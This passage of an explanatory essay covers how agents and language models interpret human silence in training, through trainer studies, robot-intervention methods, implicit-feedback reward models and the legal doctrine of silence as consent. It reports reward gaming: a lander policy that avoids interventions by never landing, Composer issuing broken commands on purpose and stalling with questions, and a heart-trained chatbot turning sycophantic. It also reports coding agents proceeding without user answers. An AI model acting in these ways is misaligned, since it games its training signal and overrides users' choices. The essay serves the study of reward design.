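Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time, but misreading it usually prevented the agent from learning the task. When the simulated trainer was balanced, a wrong assumption about its strategy mattered much less because it was rarely silent. All of these trainers followed the model exactly, so the results are a best case for I-SABL.

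Real trainers can also change their habits. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept to one strategy throughout in 85% of sessions, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. Once the dog had improved, one participant began rewarding correct responses only at random, while still ignoring mistakes. The participant's silence had at first indicated a mistake, but now it gave almost no information about whether a response was correct. Neither program can represent this change.

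### If the trainer leaves the room

The model assumes that the trainer is always watching. As an illustration that goes beyond Loftin and colleagues' work, suppose the reward-focused trainer is away from the screen half the time, regardless of what the agent does. Absence always produces silence, so the probabilities become

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57 after a correct action
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.93 after an incorrect one.

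Silence now favours "incorrect" by only about 1.6 to 1. If the trainer is away 90% of the time, the ratio is below 1.1 to 1. A reward still favours "correct" by 19 to 1, because only someone who is present can give one.

I-SABL could cope with absences that came and went at random from one action to the next, because they would have the same effect as raising μ₊ to 0.55 and μ₋ to 0.95, and the program could learn those values from the feedback. But real absences come in blocks. Suppose the dog runs left ten times for rats from the top while the trainer is making coffee. The program would treat the ten silences as independent, multiply 1.63 by itself ten times and put the odds that left is wrong at about 130 to 1. If the trainer was equally likely to be present or absent for the whole period, the correct odds are about 1.2 to 1. To avoid this mistake, an agent needs some separate sign of presence,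 such as recent keyboard activity.

Deferral creates a different gap in the model. The trainer must judge each action at once and has no way to put off the decision. Suppose a share δ of the responses that a trainer will eventually give come late, and F(t) is the share of those late responses that have arrived by time t. If q is the probability that the trainer never responds, the probability of silence at time t is

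q + (1 − q) × δ × (1 − F(t))

with q equal to 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one. If half of the responses are late and none of the late ones has arrived yet, the probabilities are again 0.57 and 0.93. At first, a trainer who is still deciding is as hard to interpret as one who may have left. As the late responses arrive, the ratio climbs from 1.6 to 1 back towards 6 to 1.

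To add this to a real agent, the developer would need data on how long trainers take to decide, collected over a long enough period to distinguish late responses from missing ones. The agent would also have to be able to revise its conclusion about a silence instead of updating only once. The trainer would need a way to indicate which action a late reward refers to, since several more rats would have appeared and left by then.

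A "not now" can also mean that an action is wrong now but would be right at another time. The model can represent this if the agent's description of the situation includes whatever makes the action right or wrong. Quarter-end and a quiet week would then be separate situations, and moving the meetings could be wrong in the first and right in the second. If the description leaves out the time of year, the trainer's feedback will look inconsistent.

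### Pac-Man and the meaning of "no comment"

An experiment with the video game Pac-Man seems to suggest that a trainer's silence is good news, although reward-focused trainers suggest the opposite. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues recruited 26 people to judge a Pac-Man character's moves in recorded games. The teachers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and were silent 30% of the time on average.

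Policy shaping treats each key press as a judgement of a single action. Let Δ be the number of positive judgements of an action minus the number of negative ones. If a teacher is right with probability C, the probability that the action is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Cederborg and colleagues set C, the assumed chance that a trainer's feedback is correct, to 0.7. One approval therefore gives an action a 70% probability of being right, and two give it about 84%. The learner multiplies this probability by its own estimate from playing the game to decide how often to try each action. A silence can count as an approval, a disapproval or nothing. If it counts as nothing, an action with no other feedback stays at 50%.

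Every teacher first judged two videos without any instruction about silence. Cederborg and colleagues then told half the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they looked new.

With the feedback from the first round, the learner scored best if it counted silence as "good". Counting silence as "good" worked better even for teachers who had been told that it meant "bad". Perhaps people tend to stay silent when things are going well, and a brief instruction doesn't overcome the habit.

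Cederborg and colleagues give a good reason to be cautious about that explanation. They also trained learners on artificial feedback that labelled either every action in the videos good or every action bad, and the "all good" learners did significantly better. The experimenters had played the recorded games and won some, while a player who moves at random almost always dies. A learner could therefore benefit from copying the videos whatever the teachers meant by their silence. Even teachers who were told that silence meant "bad" were told to save the bad key for serious mistakes, so their silences probably covered many moves that were mediocre but still better than random.

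The results from Pac-Man and the virtual dog are compatible, because the probability that an action is good depends both on the teacher's silence and on how good the actions were to begin with. Suppose 90% of the moves in a video are good, and the teacher is the reward-focused trainer from before, who is about six times as likely to stay silent after a bad move as after a good one. When the teacher is silent, the probability that the move was good only falls from 90% to 59%, so a learner that has to label it good or bad should still choose "good". If half of the moves in the video were good, the probability would fall to 14%. An experiment that included videos of poor play could therefore separate the effect of what teachers mean by silence from the effect of how good the moves were.

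The instructions affected the feedback. When Cederborg and colleagues told teachers that silence meant "good", scores fell from 462 without instructions to 447 on one game board, and from 413 to 371 on the other. Telling teachers that silence meant "bad" made little difference. Because the uninstructed round always came first, practice or boredom may also have affected the scores.

### Praise that fades

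A trainer may also stop praising an action because the agent has learned it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on the agent's earlier behaviour. Paid online participants trained virtual dogs to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In their first two attempts, some dogs cut through the forbidden area, others took a safe but slow route, and others took the best route. All the dogs then took the slow route on their third attempt.

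On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of the third attempt an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had taken the slow route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. People were at least partly praising improvement over the dog's previous behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage,

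A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected long-run reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the expected long-run reward if it behaves as usual from the start. If the dog's usual route is worth 2 points and it takes one worth 6, the advantage is 4. As the new route becomes the dog's usual one, V(s) rises to 6 and the advantage falls to zero. A trainer whose feedback follows this formula will eventually give no feedback on a habit they are happy with.

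The experiment fits the formula only roughly. A dog that repeated the slow route should have earned about zero, but its trainers gave it clearly negative ratings, perhaps to punish it for failing to improve. The study shows that feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, but it doesn't directly test when people choose to be silent, because participants had to respond to every action on a slider with "Do Nothing" at the midpoint. Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, though fatigue could also explain that.

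COACH, the learning method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, changes the agent's behaviour in proportion to the feedback, so silence changes nothing and a well-learned habit persists when praise fades. If a program instead records silence as a reward of zero, each unpraised repetition lowers the average score of a correct action, and the program may eventually try something else. COACH avoids that error, but it also learns nothing from a reward-focused trainer's silence.

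### When nobody takes over

A person can also supervise a robot by taking over the controls or pressing an emergency stop. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue that an expert gives feedback both by intervening and by choosing not to. Their method constrains the robot's estimates of how good its actions are, so that any action the expert allowed to continue must count as acceptable. In real and simulated driving, the method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about a minute of expert control.

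Leaving a robot alone is evidence that its plan was acceptable, as with the off button in Jeon and colleagues' scheme. In the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model of a person overseeing a robot, a perfectly rational overseer stops every bad plan and no good one, so the evidence is conclusive. If half of the robot's plans are bad and the overseer misses 40% of the bad ones but still stops no good ones, the probability that an uninterrupted plan is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%. If the overseer never watches the robot, the probability stays at 50%.

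Reaction time creates false approvals even when the overseer is paying attention. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and a person's feedback. The robot in their demonstration chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would make 6 to 24 more choices before a person could respond to the first. A program that labelled all of those choices as approved would wrongly learn that the behaviour just before a takeover was acceptable.

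People also put up with bad behaviour if stopping it takes effort. In Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, the model of a human supervisor includes this cost. The supervisor compares the value of what they would do with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes with probability

Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

where c is the cost of taking over and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Someone is more likely to step in when a robot rushes towards a glass jar than a plastic one, because more is at stake.

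Silence quickly becomes less informative as the effort of intervening, c, rises. Suppose the supervisor's own action would be 2 points better than a bad robot action and no better than a good one. With c = 1, the supervisor stays silent 84% of the time if they expect the good action and 16% if they expect the bad one, so silence favours "good" by about 5 to 1. With c = 3, they stay silent 99.9% and 84% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1. A robot that interpreted silence the same way in both cases would be far too confident when its controls were awkward to use.

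The formula uses what the person expects the robot to do because they have to decide before seeing its next action. Their silence may therefore reflect misplaced trust. MILE trains one neural network to represent these expectations and another to control the robot, using periods with and without interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested it with ten people who supervised a robot arm as it put a block through a matching hole. MILE predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network and better than a rule that always predicted no takeover. The method assumes that people have an accurate picture of what the robot will do, and it considers only the current moment, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers.

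### Safe behaviour that misses the point

Even an attentive supervisor may intervene only to prevent serious mistakes. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated lunar lander, which the supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A program that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground altogether. The supervisor never objected, even though the program never landed.

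Many behaviours can avoid interventions, and an agent can't tell from the supervisor's silence which is best. Pronovost and colleagues therefore start with a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that already contains some useful knowledge of the task, for example from imitating human demonstrations. Their method penalises both interventions and departures from that starting policy. In the lander example, this was enough to make the agent land.

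They also made the simulated supervisor slow or inattentive. The table shows the share of landings that succeeded with their method, RIFT, and with RLIF, an earlier method that learns only to avoid interventions.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on time | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the moments that call for intervention | 31% | 99% |
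| Misses 99% of those moments | 20% | 95% |

RIFT's robustness comes largely from its starting policy. When Pronovost and colleagues started it with a policy that had learned only to avoid interventions, its success rate barely moved from just under 50%. The missed interventions were also scattered at random, which only weakens the signal. A person who loses interest for ten minutes, or who never notices a particular kind of mistake, would leave a systematic gap. All the supervisors were programs, so these experiments can't show how common such gaps are.

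### What eight supervisors did

People don't seem to judge a robot one action at a time. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reported that people tend to take over when a robot struggles to enter a difficult stage of a task and hand back control once it is through. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined this timing more closely, using about 200,000 recorded steps from eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks.

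People intervened when the robot had recently stopped making progress. Its individual actions were about as good at those moments as when people didn't intervene. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model a supervisor who is more likely to intervene when the estimated chance of success has risen by less than some threshold over the last k steps. They compared this model with one based on the quality of the current action and with random guessing.

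| Model | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model was the best of the three, but people left the robot alone at more than 80% of the steps where the model predicted a takeover. If people intervene at 8.4% of steps, as the random model's rate implies, silence at a single step is only about 1.2 times as likely under "progressing" as under "stalled". A program can't multiply that ratio over hundreds of steps, because one decision to wait covers many of them.

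The finding about progress may partly reflect the task. According to the study's protocol, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, it isn't surprising that they waited for progress to stall. All eight participants already knew how to control robots remotely, and novices might step in sooner or wait longer.

Interventions weren't reliable guides to good behaviour either. A supervisor can correctly notice a problem without knowing how to fix it. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimate that the actions people took during a takeover led to the goal in about 3.2 times as many steps as the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from success.

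The learning method Q-OIL gives a small bonus to actions that people took during interventions, which encourages the robot to explore those actions without copying them exactly. Steps without an intervention get neither a bonus nor a penalty. The bonus is kept separate from the estimate of how well the task is going, so that the robot doesn't learn to get stuck in order to attract help. In a test with a two-armed robot putting a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the best comparison method never completed the task.

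Q-OIL doesn't have to interpret silence because the robot can also learn from the reward it gets when it completes the task. An assistant that rearranges someone's calendar gets no such reward. If its owner says nothing, it can't check whether the new schedule is better than the old one.

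## What can language models learn from users who do not react?

Most people who get a useful answer from a chatbot read it and move on without rating it or saying thanks. Developers still want to train on these conversations, because paid annotators are expensive and may not want what ordinary users want. Silence enters the training data when an annotator skips a comparison, a user leaves the chat, a programmer types past a code suggestion, or someone ignores an offer of help. The developer must label each case or leave it out, and leaving it out also affects what the model learns.

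### Skipped comparisons

A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers. If an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, the training loss is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−d)))

where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and shrinks as A pulls ahead, so training pushes the scores apart. If the annotator skips the pair, there is no winner and no loss to calculate, and the scores stay where they are.

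If annotators skip at random, the developer loses some data but the remaining choices are still representative. They may not be if skipping depends on what annotators think of the answers. Suppose 100 annotators see the same pair. Thirty clearly prefer A, 10 clearly prefer B, and the other 60 can hardly tell the answers apart and would split evenly if they had to choose. If everyone chooses, A wins 60 to 40 and the model learns a lead of log(60/40), or 0.41. If the 60 skip, A wins 30 to 10 and its lead grows to 1.10. Reinforcement learning would then optimize for a difference that most annotators barely noticed.

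Distaste can even reverse the result. Suppose A describes a violent crime in graphic detail and B is restrained. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer B and 40 prefer A, but half of those who prefer B find A too unpleasant to finish and skip the pair. A then wins 40 to 30.

A developer could instead count each skip as a tie, worth half a win to each answer.

| Share of wins for A | Near-ties skipped | Distasteful pairs skipped |
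|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses | 60% | 40% |
| Skips dropped | 75% | 57% |
| Skips counted as ties | 60% | 55% |

Counting ties corrects the result in the first case because the people who skipped were close to indifferent. In the second case they had a strong preference, and the graphic answer wins even with ties counted. Separate buttons for "about the same" and "I'd rather not judge this" would let the developer treat the two differently.

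### How long a choice takes

Response time might help, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If v is the strength of the preference for A and a is the height of the threshold, then, in suitable units,

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

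average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

With a = 1, raising v from 2 to 3 increases the share choosing A only from 98.2% to 99.8%, which would be hard to detect in a small sample. But average decision time falls by 31%, from 0.48 to 0.33. Decision times can therefore show how strongly people prefer an answer that nearly everyone chooses.

In practice, response times also include reading time. If reading adds 1 unit to both times, the drop is only 10%. Long answers take longer to read, so a program that didn't correct for reading time would underestimate how strong people's preferences about long answers are. Annotators also spend time checking facts and dealing with interruptions such as phone calls. Other choices come too quickly to reflect any reading, as when programmers dismissed code suggestions within 0.3 seconds.

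When an annotator skips a comparison, the developer knows only that the annotator had not chosen by that point, so the decision time is censored. A slow skip might suggest a near-tie, and a fast skip might suggest distaste, but a developer would have to ask annotators for their reasons before relying on either interpretation.

### Leaving because the answer was there

Search engines had a similar problem before chatbots did. Someone who leaves a results page without clicking may have found nothing useful, or may have read the answer on the page. Researchers call the second case "good abandonment". *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) lists interruptions and aimless searching as other possible reasons.

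AI-written answers at the top of the page increase the importance of good abandonment, where searchers find what they need without clicking. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to review search sessions, including video recordings. The judges considered 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries successful and 6.5% of 5,009 clicked queries unsuccessful. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these rates don't describe ordinary searches. The judges inferred success from the searchers' behaviour without asking them.

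Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to make the same judgement from behaviour alone. It counts an abandoned query as a probable success if the person spent some time on the page, did not scroll far and did not rephrase the question. Its balanced accuracy on abandoned queries was 0.68, compared with 0.45 for an older rule and 0.5 for chance.

In one experiment with a new ranking model, clicks went up but predicted good abandonment went down. A team that looked only at clicks would have seen a clear improvement, but some people may have had to click for answers they used to get on the results page.

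Not all developers of AI agents make this distinction. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an Amazon system that searches agents' logs for failures. It lists session abandonment as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, alongside a thumbs-down.

### The last reply in a chat

Every chat ends with somebody not replying. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried treating this as a sign that the chatbot's last message was bad. They took 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a social chatbot, and labelled each one "good" if the user replied and "bad" if the user left. They trained a classifier to predict the label, then had the chatbot generate 20 candidate replies and send the one the classifier scored highest. They also tried other signals, such as a long or joyful reply from the user.

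The second column shows how much more often human raters preferred the new replies to the original chatbot's than the reverse, in percentage points.

| Signal for a good message | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User's reply was joyful and at least 5 words long | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

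Training on whether users replied didn't improve the chatbot and made it more provocative, presumably because people reply to provocation. Labeling messages without a reply as "bad" also guarantees at least one "bad" message in every finished chat, however good the chatbot is, because its last message gets no reply. Most people also don't say goodbye when they leave satisfied. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found a farewell in only 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three datasets, although the rate rose above 50% in the longest ones.

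Other researchers ignore the model's last reply in a chat. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for comments such as "thank you" or "that's wrong" in a million chats with various language models. They first removed chats in which the user never wrote a second message, which left 334,319. This excluded about two thirds of the chats, including any in which the first answer was exactly what the user needed.

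A language model then searched the remaining chats and flagged 173,859 pieces of text as feedback. In a hand-checked sample, only 43% of what it flagged was real feedback, and it found only 58% of the feedback that was there. Complaints, corrections and repeated requests outnumbered praise by about 15 to 1. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical benefit.

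This imbalance makes users a little like trainers who mostly punish, so silence might be weak evidence that an answer was satisfactory. Suppose 70% of answers are satisfactory, and users praise 2% of those and complain about half of the unsatisfactory ones. An answer that draws no comment is then satisfactory with probability 0.686 / (0.686 + 0.15), or 82%. If unhappy users usually leave and only a tenth complain, the probability is 72%, so silence adds almost nothing to the initial estimate of 70%.

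Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on answers that users had praised. A human rater preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But most of the gain may have come from training on chats, whether or not users had praised the answers. When GPT-4 was the judge, the largest model won 78% of its comparisons after training on praised answers and 75% after training on randomly chosen ones.

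### When users talk about something else

A user can also keep talking without reacting to the previous answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled such messages "no feedback". They labelled every user message after the first in 109 chats and found feedback in more than half of the later ones. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found no explicit feedback in about 82% of them, complaints in 17% and praise in 1%. Much of the gap probably comes from how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues count a request to label a chart's axis as a sign that the first chart fell short, while a stricter reader would call it a new request.

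Researchers also disagree about what to do with the neutral messages:

- *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which studies developers' chats, labels a smooth move to the next step "Satisfied" and has a separate "Cannot Judge" label for unclear cases.
- Peng and colleagues relabelled about 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a reply to a similar message within two turns. They left out the remaining neutral cases.
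- *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a training method that barely changes the model when the follow-up has nothing to do with the previous answer.

Users' explicit reactions can also mislead a model. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for complying with harmful requests. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 cases out of about 186,000, all of them complaints about justified refusals. Without that correction, their smaller reward model's score on a test of recognising proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A few hundred misread complaints can evidently do a lot of damage when almost all the other users say nothing on the subject.

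It is also unclear how much models gain from the content of complaints. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained a smaller model on the rewrites. When the stronger model saw the complaint, the smaller one scored higher on a test of short questions (6.86 versus 6.38) but lower on a harder test with longer ones (23.4 versus 28.0). Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that automated judges miss the benefit. In real chats, showing a large model the complaint raised the share of problems it fixed from 70% to 89%, and a small model's from 26% to 53%. When only the answer written with the feedback fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that answer in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. However, another automated judge decided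 which problems counted as fixed, and on real chats it agreed only weakly with human checks.

Both sides of this dispute study users who responded. A model trained on their complaints could still get worse for people who were happy with the original answer and did not say so.

### One heart in a thousand messages

Meta trained a reward model directly on users' silence. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages get one. Han and colleagues labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, then built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. The other 900,000 trained the reward model to treat a message without a heart as a failure, whether the user disliked it, liked it or didn't know the heart existed.

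The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users. Meta then trained two new versions with rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety, giving hearts a small weight in one and a larger weight in the other. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one. The 28% increase was about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

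The chatbot also became more cheerful and started saying goodbye too often. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of the original version's messages and 2.8% of messages from the version with the larger weight, which sometimes repeated it turn after turn. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the version with the smaller weight and 16% in the version with the larger one. The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, which rarely get hearts.

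Much of this follows from treating every response without a heart the same way. If 80% of users like a bug fix and 80% like a warm goodbye, but users are twice as likely to press the heart for a goodbye they like as for a fix they like, the goodbye gets twice the score.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for this. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each answer: y, that the user likes it, and t, that the user would do something visible, such as copying it, if they did. If the user does not copy the answer, the probability that they liked it is

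y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose y is 0.7. If 80% of satisfied users would copy a factual answer, the absence of a copy lowers the probability that the user was satisfied from 70% to 32%. In casual conversation, where only 5% would copy the answer, the probability falls only to 69%. The reward model counts each answer as partly liked and partly disliked, in proportion to these probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets of rated answers and hid some positive ratings to imitate silence. The scores below are R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

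| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Real logs would be harder to learn from because they show only how often people copy an answer, which is the share of users who like it (y) times the share of those who then copy it (t). A copy rate of 3.5% could mean that 70% of users like the answer and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 70% of those copy it. The probability that a silent user liked the answer is 69% in the first case and under 2% in the second. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if its estimates of these probabilities are correct, so a developer would want to ask a sample of silent users whether they liked the answer.

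### Ignored code suggestions

Code editors collect reactions far faster than chatbots. Cursor, an AI code editor, predicts the programmer's next change after almost every keystroke and may display it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on the results, using a simplified version of the reward:

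- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing.

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model gets more reward by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but saw far fewer that they didn't want.

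This reward has no separate value for a suggestion that someone ignored. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the open-source project RLinf, describes a plugin that records a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit first. The plugin therefore gives the same label to a programmer who thought the code was wrong, one who is still reading after 10 seconds, and one who likes the idea but types their own version. The last case is the programmer's equivalent of good abandonment.

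The time limit could change which suggestions the model learns to show. Suppose programmers would eventually accept 30% of a certain kind of long suggestion, but three in ten of those acceptances would take more than 10 seconds. The logged acceptance rate would be 21%. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the model would learn to stop showing these suggestions because the logged rate is below the 25% threshold, even though the eventual rate is above it.

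Acceptance can hide a deferral too. A programmer may press Tab to keep working and leave checking the code until later, so the log records an acceptance before they have decided. Cursor uses evidence that takes longer to collect for Composer, its coding agent, which makes larger changes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that training on users' responses made the agent's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. An edit that stays in the code for a week is better evidence of approval than a key press, though it may remain because nobody has looked at it yet.

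Composer also shows how leaving out cases can distort training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the agent learned to issue broken commands on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point and the agent has a 20% chance of success, trying scores −0.6 on average, which is worse than getting no score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. At another point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and Cursor had to change the reward again.

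Leaving silent users out of chat data could create a similar incentive. If people complain about clear mistakes but don't respond to vague answers, and the developer trains only on answers that drew a reaction, training never penalizes vagueness.

### Ignored offers of help

Users ignore an assistant even more often when it speaks first, because they didn't ask for anything. In the graduate students' trial of a planning chatbot, ignored messages were nearly ten times as common as refusals. If a developer labeled every message either "accepted" or "rejected" and counted ignored messages as rejected, about nine in ten rejections would be silences. The "rejected" label would also combine people who meant "no" with people who meant "not now".

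Cursor's simplified reward illustrates what this would do to the calendar assistant. In the earlier example, 20% of users would accept the offer now, 60% of them see it and 90% of those reply, so the logged acceptance rate is 10.8%. That is well below the 25% needed to justify asking, so the assistant learns not to ask. Now suppose that on quiet days the 30% who would accept later are ready as well, and reply just as often. The acceptance rate on those days is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27%, so asking is justified.

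The assistant can learn to wait for a quiet day without any "not now" label, as long as its data includes how busy the user is. Without that information, if one day in five is quiet, the assistant has only the average acceptance rate of about 14% to go on, and it stops asking. It then gets no new data about the offer, so it can't learn that some of the people who ignored the offer would now accept it. Occasional offers at random times would provide that data, but they would also interrupt some people who had already decided against the offer.

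## What happens when silence is read as consent?

Coding agents often stop partway through a job to ask the user something, such as which database to use. If nobody answers, the agent can wait or choose for itself. In 2026 two popular coding tools, Claude Code and Cursor, went ahead without an answer, and many users objected. Their complaints raise an older question from philosophy and law about when silence can count as consent.

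### The silent board meeting

John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who lives in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its government. He needed this argument because few people explicitly promise to obey. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice about staying. By Locke's reasoning, Hume wrote, a man carried onto a ship while asleep would consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

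A. John Simmons (1976), in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation*, asked what would make silence a real form of consent. In his main example, the chairman of a company board announces a new time for the next meeting and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. Simmons thinks the members have consented, and his conditions for this come down to four:

- The person knows that their consent is in question.
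- The person has a clear and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to object and when the period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy. A chairman who asked objectors to show their disagreement by cutting off an arm would not get consent from the rest.
- Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

The first two conditions rule out people who misunderstood the situation or thought they had more time. The other two rule out people who understood but had no real freedom to object. Locke's traveller fails the first condition because nobody asks people on a road whether they accept the government.

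The main objection to inferring consent from inaction is that consent must be a deliberate act, and most inaction isn't deliberate. Consent has to be deliberate because it gives someone else a permission they did not have before. Simmons agrees, but he thinks the board members' silence is a deliberate act in that setting, much like raising a hand.

This answers the objection in principle but leaves a practical problem. A member who was daydreaming did not consent, but the chairman hears the same silence from her as from everyone else. He can at least see who is in the room and whether they look awake, which a program that has sent a question to a screen usually can't do.

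Consent also differs from approval. A member who had gone out for coffee might be delighted with the new time, but she has not consented to it.

### What courts and lawmakers accept

In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), the best-known English case on silence, an uncle and nephew had discussed the sale of the nephew's horse but misunderstood each other about the price. The uncle wrote to propose splitting the difference, and added that if he heard no more he would consider the horse his at £30 15s. The nephew did not reply, but he told the auctioneer who was about to sell his farm stock to keep the horse out of the sale. The auctioneer sold it by mistake. The uncle sued the auctioneer and lost, because the court held that the uncle had never owned the horse.

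The nephew apparently wanted his uncle to have the horse, so he had tacitly agreed. But he had not told his uncle that he accepted, and the judges held that the uncle had no right to make him write a letter to avoid a sale. Someone who makes an offer can't decide alone that the other person's silence will mean yes.

American law starts from the same rule but allows exceptions. Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, treats silence in reply to an offer as acceptance in only three situations:

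- A person takes the benefit of services that they had a reasonable chance to reject, and has reason to know that the provider expects payment.
- The person making the offer has indicated that silence will do, and the other person stays silent intending to accept.
- Previous dealings, or something else about the situation, make it reasonable to expect the person to speak up if they don't want the offer.

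Under a separate rule, people who treat offered goods as their own, for example by using them, generally accept the terms of the offer unless those terms are manifestly unreasonable.

The uncle might have done better under the second exception, since he had invited silence and the nephew seems to have intended to accept. But that exception depends on what the silent person intended, which a software log doesn't record. The third exception is more useful to a developer. If a user has let an assistant go ahead on every routine question for a year, and has always objected promptly to the rest, their silence means more than a new user's.

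Under Article 18 of the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (1980), silence or inactivity does not "in itself" amount to acceptance. Silence can still count as acceptance if the parties' earlier practice gives it that meaning. A buyer or seller can also accept by conduct, such as shipping the goods or paying for them.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a clear affirmative act before a company can rely on someone's consent to use their personal data. Recital 32 rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same approach in *Planet49* (2019), which concerned an online lottery with a pre-ticked box for cookies on its entry page. The court held that failing to untick the box was not valid consent, because nobody could tell objectively whether the person had agreed. They might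 not have noticed the box or read the text beside it.

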